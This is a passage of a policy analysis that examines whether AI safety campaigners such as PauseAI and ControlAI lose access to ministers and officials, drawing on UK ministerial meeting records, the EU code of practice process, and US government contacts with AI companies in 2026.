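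A difference of four appearances to none could easily be chance. If ministers paid no attention to campaigning, and each of the four appearances was equally likely to go to any of the six organisations, the chance that ControlAI and PauseAI would both get none would be (4/6)⁴, or about 20%. The table also leaves out quiet organisations that never appeared in the returns. If there were ten quiet organisations altogether, the chance would be (10/12)⁴, or about 48%.

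Including the Ada Lovelace Institute would make the difference look much less like chance, but the institute's record mostly shows that one well-established organisation had good access. With eleven appearances and seven organisations, chance alone would leave the campaigners with no appearances only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes that each appearance is independent, but a minister who has found an organisation useful is likely to invite it again.

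The Center for AI Safety's place among the quiet groups is also debatable. It doesn't march, but it organised the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, met the center on 7 October 2025. He met several Californian chip companies the same day and people from Stanford and Berkeley two days later, so he was probably visiting California, where the center is based. The center was the only group focused on extreme risks to meet a DSIT minister without other groups present, and it was a campaigner if organising a public statement counts as campaigning.

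Narayan also discussed the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, the Canadian research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who led the report and had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023. His signature evidently didn't deter officials from meeting his institute, but he is one of the most cited scientists in the world, so they would probably have wanted to hear from it whatever he had signed.

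The 2025 returns also can't show the effect of the larger marches, which began in February 2026. They do show that specialists in extreme risks had little recorded access to technology ministers even when they held no street protests. A group that had no meetings could therefore have started campaigning without losing much access.

### The campaigners ministers did meet

Technology ministers met many campaigners on other subjects. In October 2024 Chris Bryant, then a minister at DSIT, discussed a data bill with Big Brother Watch, which campaigns loudly against state surveillance. Two weeks later his colleague Maggie Jones discussed the same bill with Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group and six other organisations. These groups wanted changes to the bill, which was about to go through Parliament, so ministers had a practical reason to find out what they would object to.

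The science minister, Patrick Vallance, held a roundtable on alternatives to animal research in May 2025. The guests included Animal Aid, the RSPCA and PETA UK, which is known for deliberately shocking stunts. PETA wants to end all experiments on animals, which no British government has been willing to do immediately. But Labour had promised to work towards phasing them out, which gave ministers and campaigners something narrower to discuss. An AI safety group that wants a worldwide pause might similarly get a meeting about how to test models or report incidents.

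Bereaved families have had especially good access. Ian Russell campaigns for safer social media through the Molly Rose Foundation, named after his daughter, who died aged 14. In January 2025 he wrote publicly to the prime minister that Britain was "going backwards" on online safety. On 4 February he met the prime minister and Kyle. DSIT's returns list the foundation or Russell on at least seven dates in the fifteen months, including for one of Kendall's introductory calls as technology secretary. The letter may have helped him get the February meeting, but ministers had already been meeting his foundation, and few politicians would want to refuse to meet a grieving father.

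The closest comparison is the dispute over AI and copyright, because the same ministers were responsible and the campaigners were also attacking the government's AI policy. The government had proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. On 25 February 2025, many British newspapers carried the same front cover protesting against the proposal. Kyle held a roundtable with the creative industries on 10 March and another with newspaper publishers on 7 April. In May, the singer Elton John called the government "absolute losers" on the BBC. Kendall, who replaced Kyle in September, met John that December to discuss AI and copyright.

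Ministers had also met publishers before the newspaper protest, so the campaign didn't give publishers their first access. And a world-famous singer or an industry that owns newspapers can embarrass a minister far more than PauseAI can. But these meetings are evidence against a general rule that ministers refuse to discuss AI with people who attack them publicly. The government also had laws to write or implement on copyright, data and online safety. For the most powerful AI models, however, it had promised binding rules but published no bill, so ministers had less reason to consult anyone.

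### How unusual the imbalance is

DSIT's records also show that the balance between business and civil society depends heavily on the subject, even for one minister. From October to December 2025, Narayan had seven meetings whose only stated purpose was online safety. Five were with charities or campaign networks, though one of these was a large roundtable that included a few companies. One was with the regulator, Ofcom, and one with a technology company, Meta. In the same three months, he had dozens of meetings with companies about data centres, investment and the "AI ecosystem".

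This suggests that ministers' aims explain much of the imbalance in AI. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre in Wales has to speak to the company. Meeting a safety charity would not help with that task, even if the minister thought highly of the charity.

Ministerial meetings on medicines look more like those on AI. From July to September 2025, Vallance had seven meetings with individual drug companies, including two with Vertex, and one with a patients' charity, the Teenage Cancer Trust. The true balance may be more even, because DSIT deals mainly with research and investment, and patients' groups are more likely to approach the health department. But the comparison shows that companies can heavily outnumber charities in these meetings even when the charities don't campaign against the industry.

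Transparency International counted the meetings that senior European Commission officials had declared in the first half of 2015. About three-quarters were with business and just under a fifth with NGOs, a ratio of around four to one. The British ratio for AI, whether 8.7 or 11.2, is at least twice as large. But the Commission figure covers every policy area, including some in which NGOs are strong, so the comparison doesn't establish that meetings on AI are more lopsided than those on other technical subjects.

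### The European code of practice

The European Union gave outside groups a more formal role in its AI rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can comply.

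The Act let the AI Office invite model developers and national authorities to participate in drawing up the code, but said only that civil society, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, the office asked interested organisations and experts to apply, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary meeting in September 2024. All participants could comment on successive drafts and attend working groups, but the developers also had separate workshops with the people writing the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access.

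The Commission had a reason to treat developers differently, since the code would be of little use if none of them signed it. But for a safety group, being one of a thousand participants was weak access. It was somewhat better than answering an open consultation, because the office checked eligibility, but it did not guarantee a conversation with anyone who could change the draft.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code had much better access. Bengio, who had publicly called for a pause, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that does not campaign, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Officials chose them as individuals with technical knowledge, so their appointments are weak evidence of how the office would treat a protest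 group.

The entry conditions concerned expertise and whom an applicant represented, and did not exclude organisations that campaign. Nobody appears to have compared how many suggestions the drafters accepted from participants who protest and from those who don't. This comparison would be useful because all the participants were commenting on the same text at the same time. If the drafters accepted similar technical suggestions less often when they came from campaigning groups, that would be better evidence than a count of meetings.

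### Washington in 2026

The United States has no government-wide equivalent of Britain's record of ministers' meetings, so evidence about meetings with the executive branch comes mostly from the press. Reporters are more likely to hear about a meeting with Sam Altman than about one between a think tank and a mid-level official. A lack of press reports is therefore weaker evidence that safety groups had no meetings than their absence from the British record would be.

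The meetings that reporters covered were overwhelmingly with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In it, the companies make promises about their internal controls and their use of outside auditors. No civil society organisation signed, partly because a charity could not make such promises. Safety groups could still have advised on what the auditors should look for, but there is no public sign that the White House asked them.

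Outside groups also lost a natural point of contact. The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests advanced AI models, renamed in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its technical staff are the officials who would have the most use for a safety group's research on testing, though the centre is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model.

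In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his start. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. In June the White House told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Companies including OpenAI then told officials that the centre was important and should keep its powers. Many safety groups would have made the same argument, but the article mentions only companies making it privately to the administration.

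CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Some people hoped that closer ties to the White House would bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that politicians would soften its findings to suit the industry.

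The change probably makes safety groups' access depend more on the White House's attitude to them. A technical official in the Commerce Department might read a paper from an organisation that the president's advisers dislike. That official may be more careful once they report to those advisers, some of whom have called the whole field a front for effective altruism. This is an inference, since neither report describes the centre refusing to meet a safety group.

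Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" that autumn and gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the job of coordinating AI policy. The White House told the Associated Press that the president had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. The council will need evidence for the report, which could give safety groups a chance to contribute. Its choice of people to consult would show whether it wants to hear from critics of the industry.

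### Why officials still talked to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for government regulation and slower AI development. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". If public criticism of the government's AI policy were enough to end access, Anthropic should have lost its access that week.

Three days later, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, spoke by video to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that they discussed AI safety. The essay may have prompted the call, since Lutnick wanted to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections. If so, the officials may have been more interested in quieting Anthropic than in learning from it, and the call would have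 given Anthropic access without influence.

The Pentagon had meanwhile blacklisted Anthropic as a threat to its supply chain, and told reporters that its position had not changed. The blacklisting came from a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted conditions on how the armed forces could use its models, and the Pentagon regarded them as interference with military authority. The talks collapsed months before the essay, so the blacklisting was not a penalty for speaking out, though it could easily look like one to someone who considered only the week in September.

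Anthropic could keep talking to a department that had blacklisted it because the government needed things from the company. Officials wanted to know what its most advanced models could do and whether they were secure. They had also imposed export controls on those models, and Brown persuaded them to lift the controls over the summer. In the earlier invented example, suppose the harm to an official from losing contact with the company is 10. The official agrees to meet if 3 + 2 + 10 > 2 + 10p, which means p must be below 1.3. A probability can't exceed 1, so the official would take the meeting even if embarrassment were certain.

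A charity that published the same essay would have no models to withhold and no contract to negotiate, so its refusal cost would be zero and its limit would still be 0.3. Anthropic's experience is therefore poor evidence that a safety group can criticise the president's policy and expect a call from the commerce secretary three days later.

The company also divided the work between two people. Amodei wrote the essay, while Brown had spent the summer building relationships and had publicly praised Trump's support for data centres. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president, but Lutnick was willing to talk to Brown. Large campaigning organisations can divide the work in a similar way by not using their lobbyists as spokespeople. This is harder for a group with a handful of staff, because its best-known campaigner may also be the only person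 available to meet an official.
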